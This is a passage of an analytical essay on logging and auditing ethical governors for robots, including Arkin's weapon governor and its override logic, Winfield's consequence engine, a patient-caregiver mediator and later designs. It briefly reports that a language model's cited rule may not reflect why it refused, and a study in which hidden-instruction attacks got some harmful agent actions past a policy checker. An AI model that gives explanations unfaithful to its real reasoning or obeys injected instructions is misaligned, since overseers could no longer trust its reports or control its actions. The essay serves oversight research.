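The total also depends on what counts as one suppression. If the governor ran its tests once a second and the controller kept proposing the same attack throughout a ten-minute funeral, the log could contain 600 suppressions for what most people would call one incident.

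In the Georgia Tech simulations, the controller was set to attack every enemy it had identified, which made suppressions more likely. Arkin's group chose this default to demonstrate the governor, and expected that a robot in service would probably have ethical limits built into its controller too. Such a robot would propose fewer unlawful attacks, so its governor would suppress fewer. A fall in suppressions after a software update might therefore equally mean that the controller had improved or that the governor had got worse.

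A log may contain no suppressions because the controller proposed only lawful attacks, or no attacks at all. Or the controller may have proposed unlawful attacks and the governor failed to recognise any of them, for example because a cemetery was missing from its map.

Recording permissions as well as suppressions would at least show whether the controller had proposed any attacks. Distinguishing between the remaining explanations would require checking a sample of permitted attacks against independent information, such as satellite images or reports from people on the ground.

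Testers could also give the governor attacks they already know are unlawful. If it suppressed all 100 attacks in such a test, they could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 3% of attacks of that kind. The result would depend on where in the system they inserted the test cases. If they wrote the assertions straight onto the evidence blackboard, they would test only the rules, and a governor whose map lacked the cemetery could still get a perfect score.

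## What happens when a human overrides the governor?

In Arkin's design, people can override the governor to allow an action it suppressed or stop one it permitted. The responsibility advisor manages these overrides. Its role begins before the mission, when it shows operators what the robot has been ordered to do and prompts them to accept responsibility for it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

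Arkin and colleagues made the advisor a gatekeeper for MissionLab, so an operator has to complete five steps before a mission can start:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the advisor checks these with a server.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library of missions that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations in plain language, one at a time, and the operator accepts each one.
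4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that are new or have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

After accepting a rule, the operator sees case studies from the news, each with a summary, the laws that applied and a relevance rating. In the full design, operators would also read ethicists' opinions on similar missions. The advisor would explain how the system establishes military necessity, identifies combatants and works out a proportionate response.

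The advisor displays every obligation but relies on the operator's training for most of the prohibitions. After the convoy attack, its records could therefore show that the operator accepted "Enemy convoys must be engaged", but for the hospital rule they might show only when the operator was trained.

A typed name is good evidence that the operator had the chance to read the rules, but much weaker evidence that they understood them. The operator also accepts a rule about enemy convoys in general, not the robot's later identification of particular lorries as one. Arkin and colleagues cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that it is unjust to hold people responsible for learning machines they cannot sufficiently control. In response, the group would allow no learned changes to the rules during a mission and would explain any earlier changes before the next mission. This helps with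 rules that change, but it gives the operator no more control over how the robot identifies its targets.

### How an override changes permission to fire

Permission to fire is the true-or-false variable that enables or disables the weapons. The governor sets it, and an override reverses it:

| Governor's verdict | Override | Final permission to fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | False | The robot cannot fire |
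| False | Yes | True | People enable the weapons against the governor's verdict |
| True | No | True | The robot can carry out an attack that its orders require |
| True | Yes | False | The operator stops the attack |

Logicians call this relationship an exclusive-or, because the result is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. If G is the governor's verdict and H is the human override, then:

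**Final permission = G ⊕ H**

An investigator could not tell from an entry that read only "override: yes" whether someone had stopped an attack or forced one, so the log also has to include the governor's verdict.

Any two of the three values in the exclusive-or determine the third, which is useful to investigators. If the override entry were missing but the log showed that the governor had forbidden an attack and the weapons were enabled anyway, an investigator would still know that either someone had overridden the governor or the system had malfunctioned.

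The third row of the table is harder to interpret because the absence of an override does not show that a human approved the attack. The operator may have agreed with it, been looking at another screen, or lost contact with the drone. American policy does not imply that someone approves each shot. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that can select and attack targets without further input, even if a supervising operator can override them.

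### Why forcing fire is harder than stopping it

One operator can stop an attack immediately from the console. Arkin described this control to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". The design calls for showing the operator which obligations the robot will neglect as a result, but the operator does not have to read an explanation before the stop takes effect.

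Forcing an attack takes much longer. The advisor displays each prohibition that the attack would break, along with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion. The operator can ask to see the underlying law and must check off each prohibition. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, then enter codes. If the system accepts the override, it automatically notifies US military lawyers and international authorities, although Arkin and colleagues do not specify which.

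This asymmetry makes sense if wrongly killing someone is worse than wrongly holding fire. Holding fire by mistake may let an enemy escape or leave friendly troops without support, but commanders may still have other ways to respond.

The warning display could leave out important information. If the interpreter stops at the first broken prohibition, the officers might see one violation when there were three. Unless the system ran the civilian harm estimate separately, two officers who forced the cemetery attack would also be accepting responsibility for casualties that nobody had calculated.

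The two-person rule modifies a precept in the Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*. The original precept applies to all weapons fire, not just overrides. It calls for two separate messages from the "authorized entity(ies)", which could mean one person acting twice, or even a machine. Arkin's group required two different entities. The guide also reports a review of more than 115 policy documents, none of which covered the precept.

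The second person adds less protection if they follow the first. If two officers would each wrongly approve one in ten unlawful overrides and they judged independently, both would approve one in a hundred. If the junior officer always did what the superior wanted, the rate would still be one in ten. The obvious pair, an operator and their immediate superior, is not very independent.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) no longer includes the two-message precept as a separate entry in its main list. The list instead calls for common controls and status displays for functions such as manual override. Another precept allows firing with consent from either a human or an authorised control system that uses criteria the operator set or verified beforehand.

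### What the log can record during an override

The governor keeps checking the constraints while an override is in force. If an attack would break a rule, the system warns the operator before letting them fire, a sequence Arkin and colleagues call a "two-trigger" pull. It can also warn that no obligation requires the attack.

A log could therefore record whether the rules allowed each shot, alongside the human decision. This would tell readers more than a single notice that two officers had overridden the governor. If the officers forced an attack near a cemetery and the target then moved next to a hospital, the log could record that the second shot broke a different rule from the first.

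The record of an override would not show who was right. Suppose the drone's map put the cemetery a kilometre from its real position, and the officers could see an empty field on live video. Their override might be lawful, but the notice to the lawyers would still list it as a violation of the cultural-property rule. The published design requires operators to acknowledge the violation and does not mention a place for them to dispute it. A useful log would need one, along with the video or other evidence the officers relied on.

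The log would also need to record what the override did. Arkin and colleagues describe two methods, reversing the permission variable and removing individual constraints, which could have very different effects in the cemetery case. If the officers removed only the cultural-property rule, the governor could test the attack against the remaining rules and search for a proportionate way to carry it out. The attack might still fail those tests, because the target's military necessity was only 2. Reversing the permission variable would skip all of them. The published accounts do not explain how the two methods fit together.

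### What if the governor changes its verdict?

The exclusive-or has a potentially dangerous weakness if an override stays set while the situation changes. In a variation on the convoy scenario, the governor permits the attack, but the operator notices the taxi and stops it. The convoy then drives up to the hospital, where no available weapon could destroy it without damaging the building:

| Situation | Governor's verdict | Override | Final permission to fire |
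|---|---|---|---|
| The convoy is on the road near the taxi | True | Yes | False |
| The convoy is beside the hospital | False | Yes | True |

The operator has not touched the console since stopping the attack, but the same override setting now enables the weapons. This also bypasses the two-person rule, because one person set the override and nobody else approved an attack. The setting could have this effect the next time the governor rechecks the rules.

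The opposite change is also possible. Two officers might force an attack on the fighters in the cemetery, only for the fighters to leave before the drone fires. If the attack then passes all the tests, the governor's verdict becomes true and the override disables the weapons. This is less dangerous, but it would confuse officers who thought they had ordered the drone to fire.

These examples follow from the published table and are not reported failures. Arkin and colleagues do not specify how long an override lasts. They may have meant it to expire after one verdict, which would remove the problem. Even with the weapons enabled, something still has to propose or trigger the attack, as the controller did by default in the Georgia Tech test scenarios.

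A safer design would use separate commands for stopping and forcing fire. Let S mean that someone has ordered a stop and A mean that two people have authorised an attack:

**Final permission = ¬S ∧ (G ∨ A)**

Here a stop command always disables the weapons, whatever the governor's verdict, and takes priority over any active authorisation to attack. An authorisation would still need to apply to a particular target and expire after a short time, or it could enable an attack on something the officers had never considered.

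Separate commands would also prevent two operators from cancelling each other's overrides. If each press of a stop button simply reversed the permission variable, a second operator who pressed it to be safe would enable the weapons again. In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense asks designers to prevent hazardous transitions between system modes, and an override that reverses without a separate command would be a clear example.

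A log that recorded only button presses would omit the dangerous moment in the convoy example, because nobody pressed anything when the convoy reached the hospital. To capture that moment, the log would need an entry whenever the governor's verdict, the override or the final permission changed.

### Changes that leave no override entry

People can often get the result they want without overriding the governor, by changing its settings before the mission. Suppose a drone identifies a lorry as a military target with 85% certainty, and the mission requires 90%. The governor suppresses the attack, and overriding it would take two people and a notice to lawyers. If someone had set the threshold at 80% before take-off, the lorry would have passed the discrimination test, and the log would contain no suppression at that stage and no override.

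Raising the target's military necessity could have the same effect. Someone could also redraw a kill zone, add an obligation to attack a new type of target, or switch off a prohibition. Any of these changes could affect dozens of attacks, while an override might affect only one.

The design includes some safeguards. Changes to the laws of war in long-term memory require two-key permission, and operators must accept in writing any that occur after their training. It is less clear whether switching a rule's activity field counts as such a change. A new order to attack lorries would also appear among the obligations on the advisor's screen. The published procedure does not list certainty thresholds or necessity levels among the items the operator must accept one by one, but the required explanations of targeting and necessity might cover them.

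Many of these changes could be legitimate. Commanders have to adapt the rules of engagement to each mission, and a higher certainty threshold might make sense in a city than at sea. But an investigator who looked only at overrides could mistake permissive rules for an obedient crew. The log should therefore include the settings at take-off, their previous values, and the name of whoever changed them.

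Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, places most of the important human judgment at this earlier stage. He argues that people remain in control of an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. He thinks policy should treat a lawful attack plan made by trained and certified staff as sufficient human judgment to launch the weapon. His proposed planning checklist includes flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

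If Deveraux is right, overrides will be a small part of the record of human decisions, especially where communications are poor and an operator may be unable to send an override. He also proposes mission reports, investigations and possibly a database of mishaps similar to the one for aviation safety. These could reveal an unlawful attack that the governor wrongly permitted. Under Arkin's design, such an attack would not trigger an override notice.

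### Should anyone be able to force an attack?

Arkin and colleagues are unsure that it should be possible to force fire at all. They generally advise against using this kind of override, and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out so that operators have no opportunity to use it to break the laws of war. The final permission would then be:

**Final permission = G ∧ ¬S**

Under this rule, humans could only make the robot more restrained. The group claims that the system could then "only err on the side of not firing". That is true of the human override, but the governor could still permit an unlawful attack that nobody stopped.

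Arkin and colleagues take their reason for considering forced fire from Michael Walzer, who discusses breaking the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Walzer holds that the victims keep their rights even then, and that whoever overrides those rights must bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues conclude that a robot should always follow the law, but that a human might be allowed to break it in such a case. In their view, an override turns the robot from an autonomous agent into an extension of the soldier, who must accept full responsibility.

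This argument supports a much narrower power than the one in the design. An operator and their immediate superior will rarely be in a position to judge that a catastrophe justifies breaking the laws of war, and the proposed procedure does not require them to show that there is a catastrophe.

A stronger reason to allow forced fire is that the governor may be wrong about the facts, as in the example of the misplaced cemetery. In that case it would be better to correct the map and run the governor again, since the attack would still have to pass every other test. This could be too slow if friendly troops were under attack.

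Removing the override could also lead commanders to loosen the governor's settings before a mission if they expect it to obstruct them. That would leave no override entry in the log and would affect many more attacks than an override would. Leaving out forced fire is probably still safer, but only if the log records changes to the settings as carefully as it would have recorded overrides.

### What the group built, and whether notices deter anyone

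The prototype covered only part of this plan. The working advisor handled authorisation before a mission and used a stand-in server instead of the military network. The override interface was still a concept, although one of the project's videos demonstrates an operator interface for the governor.

In the advisor's feasibility test, an experimenter played the new user, and the software retrieved and presented the rules for two missions its makers had prepared. The test provides no evidence about how a real operator would respond to the warnings, particularly one who was tired or under pressure to attack.

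The notice to lawyers is meant to influence that response. Arkin and colleagues write that it will "certainly" help make an override a well-considered decision, because the operator knows the authorities will hear about it immediately. Arkin was more cautious when he told Communications of the ACM that the notice "hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". Neither statement comes with experimental evidence.

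In 2009 the group was running experiments to test whether people who used the advisor followed the laws of war and rules of engagement more closely than people who did not. Arkin's final report that September describes the advisor as "prototyped and demonstrated" but gives no results from these experiments. Even a positive result would not have shown that the record itself improved compliance, because the advisor also teaches operators the rules and makes them stop to read.

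A notice might discourage justified overrides as well as unlawful ones. An officer who knew the map was wrong might still hold back to avoid a legal review, and one who wanted to stop an attack might hesitate if stops also went on their record. To measure the effect of notices, researchers could give every operator the same display and tell only half of them that lawyers would be notified. They would need to count both the unlawful attacks operators forced and the justified overrides they failed to make.

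## What have governors on other robots shown?

Outside war, researchers have tried governors on physical robots and asked older people to judge the behaviour of one of the robots. Arkin and colleagues argued in 2012 that robots in eldercare and childcare also need enforced moral standards. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier projects, one of them Winfield's own, that had given real robots even limited moral principles.

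### Simulating every option

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, worked with Blum and Liu to give a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine" (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). This software simulates each action open to the robot and predicts the danger to the robot and to anyone nearby. A set of rules then picks an action. The Georgia Tech governor acts only after the controller proposes an attack, whereas the consequence engine compares all available actions, including standing still.

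Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a person walking towards a hole. The robot has four options, and the engine scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
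| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the rules select the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise they select the action least dangerous for the person, which in this case is to drive into the person.

If the log recorded only the collision, the robot would look faulty. The four predictions show that every other action would have let the person fall. The Georgia Tech governor's suppression messages include nothing like the last row of the table, because that governor does not predict what will happen if the robot holds fire.

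### The robot that hesitated

The group tested the engine on an e-puck, a small robot common in research laboratories. Other e-pucks stood in for people. They drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles, but they could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The robot with the engine could rescue one of the others by driving close enough to make it swerve. Twice a second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves.

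In the first trial, the robot was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, it diverted one endangered robot in every run. The paper does not give the number of runs in either trial, so these perfect records are hard to assess. The third trial had 33 runs, each with two endangered robots that started at the same distance from the hole. The robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, which works out to 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none. With so few runs, the true rate of rescuing at least one robot could plausibly be between about 41% and 73%.

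In one of the failed runs, the engine detected danger to both robots standing in for humans within about six seconds. The rescuer tried to reach both at once and missed both, then turned around and continued to its destination. Winfield (2014) described the rescuer's behavior in a failed run as "dithering".

The engine did not favour either robot and had no rule for breaking the tie. It also started afresh in every cycle, so the rescuer could reverse a choice it had made half a second earlier. Rescues happened because the two endangered robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they considered the choice of rule a matter of ethics, not engineering.

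A log of broken safety rules would have been empty for the failed run, since the robot avoided the hole and reached its destination. A trace of its predictions would have shown two other robots in danger and no clear preference for helping either. An investigator could then tell that the robot had hesitated rather than failed to detect the danger.

The trace would also help explain the successful runs. Someone who read only that the robot had rescued the robot on the left might wonder why it preferred that one. The predictions would show that the engine had simply detected the danger to that robot half a second sooner.

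### What the predictions leave out

A full trace of the failed run would be long, because the engine had time to simulate about 1,300 moves in the 21 seconds it lasted. Winfield and colleagues ran the engine on a laptop partly to make logging easier. They published the robots' paths, snapshots and rescue counts, but not the scores.

An investigator would also need to know how the engine turned its predictions into a choice. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) formally verify a simplified version of the engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They explain that the e-puck gave each move a weighted total based on its distance from the destination, the danger to itself, the danger to the other robots and its distance from them, then chose the move with the highest total. The e-puck did not run the if-then rules directly, but the group picked weights that made the totals work like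 the rules.

A later version of the engine, which ran on a humanoid robot, also used this kind of scoring. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a small change in the code, even a typing error, could completely reverse the robot's priorities. If someone typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign before the term for danger to humans, the robot would favour moves that let people fall. A log of the totals would look normal, because the robot would still choose the highest one. If the log kept the predictions separately, a reader would see "person falls" next to the winning total.

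Dennis and Fisher also note that the original engine tested every move on a grid, while the humanoid's tested only a limited set generated by the robot's underlying controller. If all of those options were bad, the trace would show that the robot had chosen the least bad one, but not whether the controller had missed a better one.

The predictions also rest on simple assumptions. The e-puck's engine predicted that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. Its frequent updates corrected most of the resulting errors. However, the group had programmed the map of the arena in advance, so the engine could not account for a new obstacle. The trace would contain predictions for an arena without that obstacle and would not reveal the error.

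### A governor for conversations

Parkinson's disease can stop people from moving their facial muscles normally, leaving them with a blank expression that caregivers may misread as coldness or lack of interest. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) adapted the weapon governor for a robot that sits in on conversations between patients and caregivers and steps in when something goes wrong.

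This governor does not check the robot's own proposals. It monitors the people, and the robot does nothing unless someone breaks a rule. The weapon governor needed only one output, permission to fire, but a mediator needs different responses to shouting and to silence. Shim and Arkin therefore gave each rule an extra field that links it to a set of responses:

| Rule | Type | What triggers it | Example of a response |
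|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient uses more than a set number of offensive words | "Let's calm down now." |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, except to say things like "uh-huh" | "Let's calm down now." |
| Withdrawal | Prohibition | The patient stays quiet for longer than a set time | "Could you please answer those questions?" |
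| Staying | Obligation | The seat sensor fails to detect the patient for longer than a set time | A request to come back |
| Safety | Obligation | The situation matches a risk stored in advance | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." |

As in the weapon governor, the rules test evidence assertions, many of which depend on thresholds that the researchers planned to set by experiment. The robot measures the patient's usual volume during the first few minutes of a session, so if the patient arrives angry, the baseline may be too high for later shouting to trigger the rule. Parkinson's disease often makes speech softer, and the withdrawal rule could mistake a quiet voice for silence. The assertion would be the same whether the patient was speaking quietly or not at all, so the log would need the measured volume and the threshold to help distinguish them.

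"Obligation" has a different meaning in the patient-caregiver governor than in the weapon governor. In the weapon governor, an obligation is true when the robot has an order to attack. In the patient-caregiver governor, the formula for the obligation to stay is true when the patient has broken it by leaving the seat. Someone used to reading one governor's log could easily misread the other's.

The rules are also one-sided. The governor is supposed to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, but all its rules except the safety rule apply only to the patient. If a caregiver shouted and the patient shouted back, the 2015 version's log would record only the patient's shouting, making the patient look like the cause of the argument. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), Arkin gave the example of a patient or caregiver starting to yell at the other,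 so a later version may have covered both.

The origin field would help a clinician question these rules. The three rules about anger draw on general advice on anger and a manual for treating substance abuse, not on guidance about Parkinson's disease. An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's patients reviewed the rules and objected that the robot's responses should not blame patients. The expert also wanted the safety rule to take priority and the patient's diagnosis to play a larger part. Shim and Arkin revised the design accordingly.

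If several rules apply, the governor ranks the responses by priority. It then picks a suitable phrase and gesture at random, so the same evidence could produce different behaviour in a second run. A log would therefore have to include the words and gesture the robot used.

The governor also keeps a short-term history of its interventions, their delay and how well they worked, so it can avoid repeating one that failed. An investigator could use this history to see whether the patient stopped shouting after the robot spoke, but Shim and Arkin present it as a way to choose the next response, not as a permanent record.

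### What the people in the study judged

The expert's review was the only evaluation in the 2015 paper. The researchers later installed the governor on a humanoid robot and staged several situations in which it would intervene. They showed videos of these situations to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot had behaved appropriately. *Intervening Ethical Governor*, an online summary by Shim, reports that the robot intervened at the right time and in the right manner in the staged situations, and that the interviews produced suggestions for improving its rules and behaviour. The summary does not give the number of participants or their ratings.

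Arkin told Weng in February 2017 that tests with people aged 50 or older were under way. The tests had not yet included Parkinson's patients, but the group hoped to include them in the final year of the grant.

These interviews can show whether people find a response polite or patronising, which matters for a robot that comments on their behaviour. They are weak evidence about the rest of the system because the researchers staged the scenes, as Arkin's group did for the weapon governor. Someone who finds "Let's calm down now" reasonable in a video may also resent hearing it as an angry patient. The interviews could not show whether the robot's presence helped patients and caregivers get on better.

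Pettinati and Arkin (2018) later proposed a model that identifies problems in the relationship and chooses an intervention for the most urgent one. A robot using this model would need to log how it ranked the problems, because it might respond to a minor disagreement while the patient felt humiliated.

### Adding learned estimates of risk

Some newer designs combine explicit rules with machine-learned risk estimates. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) cites two from 2026, an architecture called GRACE and a governor for robots that handle objects. According to its brief account, these designs separate reasoning about what is permissible from pursuing the robot's goals, so that people can understand and challenge the verdicts. The account does not cover what either design logs or how its developers tested it.

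Learned estimates would make a log harder to check. Suppose a robot arm stops because a neural network estimates the risk of crushing someone's hand at 0.8 and a rule forbids anything above 0.5. Anyone can check the rule, but an investigator would need the camera images and the exact version of the network to check the 0.8.

Batzorig and colleagues describe their own proposal, "mechanical conscience", in much more detail. It occupies the same position as the Georgia Tech governor but adjusts an action instead of simply blocking it. Each norm has a score φᵢ, which is negative if the action breaks the norm, and a weight αᵢ. The total violation is:

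**Ψ = Σ αᵢ × max(0, −φᵢ)**

If the controller proposes action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimises:

**‖u − u₀‖² + η × Ψ(u)**

The first term keeps the new action close to the original. The second penalises violations, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The formula does not guarantee an acceptable action, although Batzorig and colleagues say that the filter changes an action only as much as it must to make it acceptable. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 10 near a person, the limit is 5, the norm's weight is 1 and η is 4. The formula gives a speed of 8, which still breaks the limit. With η at 10 or more, the robot would slow down to 5. A log entry that read "action corrected" could therefore describe an action that was still forbidden.

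The proposal also includes a running total called mechanical guilt, which its designers say human overseers could audit directly:

**G = Σ γᵗ × Dₜ**

Here Dₜ is the violation at step t, and γ is a number up to 1. If γ is less than 1, later violations count for less. With γ at 0.95, a violation at step 50 adds less than 8% as much as an identical one at the start. An auditor who relied on the total could miss a robot whose behaviour was getting worse, so the log should keep each violation separately. The designers also want the expected total to approach zero over long use, but the total can never go down, so this could happen only if the robot never broke a norm.

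Mechanical guilt depends on the robot's estimate of its situation as it acts, whereas Arkin's guilt variable depends on the damage observed after a strike. An optional term adds a penalty when the robot is unsure, but if the robot confidently mistook a person for a post, the mistake would add no guilt.

The tests so far are simulations. In the most detailed one, which was run 200 times, four robots headed for separate destinations in a shared space. Without the filter, near-collisions occurred in 18.7% of time steps. Filtering each robot separately reduced this only to 17.9%, while adding a rule about the distance between pairs reduced it to 3.1%. A further rule for the whole group reduced it to 2.4%, though task completion fell from 96.4% without the filter to 91.5%. Separate logs for each robot could miss this kind of problem, because every robot could obey its own rules while the group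 kept nearly colliding. Batzorig and colleagues leave tests on physical robots and comparisons with other ethical governors to future work.

### From sensor to action

The records these systems could produce cover different parts of the path from sensing to action:

| System | Source of the evidence | Reasoning a log could contain | Action and result | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech weapon governor | Target information supplied by the scenario | Assertions, the rule that blocked the attack, and damage estimates if the weapon search runs | The verdict; observed damage if the ethical adaptor is running | Simulation |
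| Consequence engine | External cameras that track the robots | Predicted danger and total score for each simulated move | The chosen move and the robots' actual paths | Physical robots standing in for people |
| Patient-caregiver governor | Microphones and a seat sensor in the design | Assertions and triggered rules | The robot's words and gesture, and how well they worked | Expert review; interviews about videos of a humanoid robot |
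| Mechanical conscience | Positions in the simulation | How badly the action breaks each norm | The adjusted action and the running guilt total | Simulation |

The consequence engine could provide the fullest record of the reasoning, since it covers actions the robot rejected as well as the one it took. The patient-caregiver governor's record could start earlier, with the sound of a voice, and continue until after the robot had responded. In principle, it covers the most steps from sensing to response, but the governor's published evaluations provide little evidence about the sensing.

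Perception was easy in the consequence engine's trials too. The robots wore small hats with reflective markers that tracking cameras used to identify them and measure their positions. The software never had to work out which robot was the "human" or whether there was a hole. Dennis and Fisher found this was common in the case studies they surveyed, which either used very simple methods to interpret evidence or received it in a convenient form from another source.

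The cameras tracked where the robots went, so the researchers could compare the engine's prediction for the chosen move with what happened. They could not check the predictions for the other 29 or so moves in each cycle, because the robot never made those moves.

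## Does a logged rule show that the rule caused the decision?

When the governor stopped the cemetery attack, it gave the cultural-property rule as the reason. An investigator could take that message as evidence for three different claims:

1. The rule was true of the case: the fighters really were close to a place that the rule protects.
2. The governor evaluated the rule: it tested the rule's formula against its evidence, and the formula came out true.
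3. The rule was decisive: without it, the drone would have attacked.

The suppression message is direct evidence only that the governor evaluated the rule, not that the rule applied to the case or decided the outcome. If the map had misplaced the cemetery, the governor could have evaluated the rule and found that it applied to what was really an empty field. If someone had deactivated the rule, it would still have applied to the case, but the governor would never have tested it. Even a rule that applied and was evaluated may not have been decisive, if something else would have stopped the attack anyway.

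### Evaluating a rule and citing one afterwards

The message is good evidence for the limited purpose of identifying which test blocked the attack. When the interpreter finds that a prohibition's formula is true, that result both blocks the attack and determines which prohibition the message names. The message would identify the wrong test only if a bug attached the wrong description.

An explanation from a learned model has no such connection to the decision. A language model with a list of rules in its instructions may refuse a request and cite one of the rules when a user asks why. The citation is also generated text, and it is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the refusal.

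*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) shows how a relevant rule can make little difference to a decision. Eight language models decided cases from written facts and rules, accompanied by a personal narrative they were supposed to ignore. Under some of the rules, such narratives were inadmissible. Across 10,473 responses, removing those rules shifted the outcome by only 0.9%, and the paper concludes that they were "not causally necessary". A model that cited an inadmissibility rule to justify its decision would have cited a rule that applied to the case, but it would probably have made the same decision without that rule. The experiment removed only this kind of rule, so it does not show that language models ignore rules in general.

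Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, trace the difficulty to what they call "flattening". A single learned policy combines the pursuit of a goal with the norms that should limit it, so no one can inspect or remove a norm separately. Their design, GRACE, has a logic-based module that works out which types of action are permissible, a second module that chooses an action, and a guard that blocks violations. Because the logic module also informs the second module, the second module may never propose a forbidden action. A rule could therefore change the system's behaviour without the guard ever blocking an action. Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an AI therapist and leave its empirical evaluation to future work.

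Some software called an ethical governor has no rules to cite. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a language classifier to read a description of a robot arm's task and calculate a risk score:

**R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V**

Here p is the estimated probability that the task is unsafe, U is the classifier's uncertainty and V is the variance of its probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. A log could contain all three terms, but an investigator would have no rule to switch off. In a test on written descriptions, the classifier also missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones.

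### When the formula does not match the law

Each rule in the Georgia Tech governor has a description that people read and a formula that the interpreter runs, so the message can cite one rule while the governor applies another.

Take the prohibition on attacking enemy units outside the mission boundaries. Arkin's group did not print its formula, but a programmer could write it as:

**TargetDiscriminated AND NOT TargetWithinKillZone**

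If the programmer leaves out the NOT, the description still states the rule correctly, but this rule's code now blocks every attack inside a kill zone and none outside one. The cemetery was inside a kill zone, so the governor would still have been right to hold fire there, but the log might have cited a real rule and given a false reason, that the fighters were outside the mission boundaries. Someone who checked only the outcome of the cemetery case would have missed the error. The convoy case would have exposed it, because the governor would have blocked an attack that it should have permitted.

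A similar reversal happened in customer-service software. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules, and a simple program checks each of an AI agent's actions against them. One telecoms policy required staff to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The software turned this into a ban on sending payment requests for overdue bills, although those are the only bills for which requests should be sent. When the program blocks an action, it returns the original policy sentence stored with the rule. An agent that had correctly checked the bill would have been blocked, and the reason given would have been the policy sentence it had followed.

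Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations in which an agent had worked without the rules. They counted how often each rule would have blocked an action in a conversation that ended successfully. The reversed rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded a different action, restoring a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44. The condition itself was fine, so deleting it everywhere would have removed a useful safeguard.

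Testers could replay recorded attack proposals through a weapon governor in the same way, after lawyers had judged which ones were lawful. A rule that blocked nearly all the lawful attacks would probably contain a mistake. The replay would not show what the robot would have proposed next if the governor had blocked a proposal during the original run. It would also do little to help testers find rules that block too rarely.

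NOMOS had rules with that fault as well. In tests built around a workplace chat application, one rule checked for a "recipient" detail that the action it should have guarded did not have, so the rule could never be true. The tests included 105 attacks that used hidden instructions to try to make the agent misbehave, and 15 of them got a harmful action through. Repairing the rule reduced that number to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rule was much broader. Before the repair, a log would have listed the rule as active and tested, with the result "false" every time.

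A mismatched name could do the same to the cultural-property rule. If the formula looked for "TargetNearCulturalSite" while the evidence generator wrote "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", the interpreter might treat the missing assertion as false and allow the attack. To confirm that each rule can be true, testers would need at least one scene in which it should be.

Errors of this general kind were common in NOMOS. Structural defects affected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of the 53 for a retailer before any repairs. A language model wrote those rules, so the rates are weak evidence of how often programmers make such errors. But Yu and colleagues also wrote reference rules by hand to score the system, and an audit of 160 actions found three violations that the handwritten rules had missed.

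One safeguard is to have two teams translate the same law separately and compare their verdicts. Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison between the software's rules and rules they wrote by hand. The handwritten rules also rejected all 228 airline actions and 153 of the 159 retail actions that the software's rules blocked. Such agreement is reassuring, but two teams could misread the law in the same way or block the same action for different reasons, so they should compare their reasons too.

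### Switching off the cemetery rule

Suppose the formula is correct. To find out whether the cultural-property rule was decisive, an investigator would set its activity field to inactive and rerun the case with the same proposal, evidence and settings. The original log cannot answer the question, because the later tests never ran. The rerun could end in four ways:

| With the cultural-property rule off | Result | Was the rule decisive? |
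|---|---|---|
| Another prohibition is true | Suppression | No |
| No prohibition is true, but no obligation is true either | Suppression | No |
| An obligation is true, but the search finds no proportionate attack | Suppression | No |
| An obligation is true, and the search finds a proportionate attack | Fire | Yes |

The drone probably had orders to attack gatherings of soldiers, so unless one of the unpublished prohibitions also applied, the answer depends on the weapon search. The target's military necessity was 2, which allows only low collateral damage.

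If the fighters were alone, a GBU-12 bomb could probably pass the search. The drone would fire, and the rule would have been decisive.

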